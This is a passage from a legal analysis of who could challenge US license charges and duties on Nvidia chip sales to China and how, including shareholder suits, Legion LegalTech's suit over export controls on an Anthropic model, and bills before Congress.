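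A rival could instead challenge the license directly by arguing that BIS granted it for an unlawful reason. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that people harmed by a discretionary decision can generally challenge its legal basis, even if the agency might lawfully reach the same result again. This approach would solve much of the standing problem but make the claim itself harder to win, because ECRA forbids charging a fee but has no provision voiding a license that someone paid for.

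#### Buyers and states

Chinese buyers and taxing states have a simpler claim, because their injury comes from the charge, not the license. Dong cites *General Motors Corp. v. Tracy* (1997), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a customer can challenge a tax on its supplier. She doubts that Alibaba or Tencent would sue, since they would rather pay more than lose access to the chips. They also might not have an injury, because Nvidia has acknowledged that it may be unable to pass on "all or any" of the 15 percent charge to its customers, and Dong presumes the same of the 25 percent duty.

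If Nvidia bears the cost, its taxable income falls, which helps the states. Dong gives the formula that most of them use:

State tax = state tax rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

Suppose a company earns $50 billion on $100 billion of sales, including $10 billion of sales in California. The state taxes a tenth of the company's income, so $5 billion of that income is taxable there. The company then sells another $2.4 billion of chips in China at the same 50 percent margin. Its income rises to $51.2 billion, but California's share of its sales falls to about 9.77 percent, so the taxable amount is still $5 billion. A 15 percent charge on the new sales reduces the company's income by $360 million. This lowers California's taxable amount by about $35 million, which costs the state about $3.1 million at its 8.84 percent rate.

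California would recover that $3.1 million whether the ruling removed the charge or ended the sales, because sales without the charge would add nothing to the state's revenue. A state therefore avoids the remedy problem unless the company's profit margin in China, even after the charge, is higher than its average margin elsewhere.

A state's loss from the charge may not be specific enough for it to sue. In 1992 the Supreme Court let Wyoming sue over an Oklahoma law that cut Wyoming's revenue from a tax on mined coal. But courts are wary of claims that a federal policy reduced a state's revenue in general, since almost every policy does that to some state. A claim over the charge would fall between these two kinds, because a state could calculate its loss, but only from the accounts of a company that might not want to help.

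### The Nvidia shareholders' suit

Shareholders do not need a license from BIS either. On January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation, two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in a Delaware state court. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, they relied on ECRA's ban on fees but asked the court only for access to company records. A win would not cancel either charge. No ruling or settlement appears to have followed.

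The records could still be very important because they might show what officials demanded and whether Nvidia paid. They became harder to get in 2025, when Delaware amended its law on shareholder inspections. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21’s Amended Books and Records* describes heavier evidentiary burdens for anyone who wants more than a defined set of core documents.

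A records demand can lead to a lawsuit, as it did over the government's stake in Intel. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, demanded documents in November 2025 and the following March filed a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) describes his claim that Intel gave the government $11 billion of stock under "extortionary threats" and got nothing meaningful in return. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports.

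Nvidia's shareholders could try the same thing, arguing that directors may not knowingly agree to an unlawful payment even if it is good for business. They would have difficulty proving damages, because fifteen percent of Nvidia's reported H20 sales under the licenses was only about $7.5 million, and the deal was supposed to reopen a market worth billions.

Another attempt to obtain the records failed in a Houston prosecution over smuggled Nvidia chips. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered the Justice Department to produce White House communications about the deals that allowed chip sales to China. He withdrew the order in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

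### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The challenge to the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models involved a much more direct injury. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that losing Fable caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because the company could not win back lost ground in such a fast-moving market.

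Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the directive exceeded ECRA, and it asked the court to vacate the directive, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The letter went to Anthropic, not Legion, but it led to the shutdown within hours, and an order lifting it would probably have restored Legion's access. No rival of Nvidia can show that a ruling would remedy its harm so directly.

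Legion would still have faced ECRA's limits on judicial review. The clearest command it could have cited was probably the requirement that the government give public notice and take comments before identifying a technology for interim controls. A judge would have had to decide whether skipping a required process violates a specific prohibition.

The judge never decided that question, because the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case. Legion might have been able to continue, since stopping the disputed conduct does not always end a lawsuit, especially if the conduct could recur. But a small company with its software working again had little reason to pay for more litigation. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis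 Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The case did not involve a license charge.

### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress can see documents that shareholders and rivals cannot. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read the first H200 license and called for legislation, but disclosure rules kept them from describing the license, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

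One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each license by joint resolution. The resolution would need the President's signature or, if he vetoed it, a two-thirds vote in both houses. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill does not prohibit charges, but it would weaken the President's position in a negotiation because he could no longer promise a company a license on his own authority.

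Attention later shifted to smuggling. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang was the only witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, where senators questioned him about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, the chairman, Tim Scott, spoke about intermediaries and remote access but did not mention license charges. He said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matters before the committee. Those records could help a later challenger if they include the license negotiations.

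Scott cleared the way for three export control bills to join the annual defense policy bill, and the House included them in its final version. As of December 9, Congress was on track to pass that version within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. It would keep the government from extending the 25 percent arrangement to those chips, but would apparently leave the H200 license rule and its duty in place.
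- **The Chip Security Act**, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. It concerns diversion and not payment.
- **The Match Act** deals with chipmaking equipment, which neither charge covers.

The Remote Access Security Act likewise concerns BIS's licensing authority and does not address what the government may charge. Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027, expire with the current Congress.

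The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could decide by law how far officials may consider revenue or ownership stakes when they make export control decisions. To reach the 25 percent duty, such a law would have to cover payments that another agency collects under another statute. It would also need to say who may sue, or lawsuits would face the same problems of standing and review. A president who wanted to keep the revenue could veto the bill.
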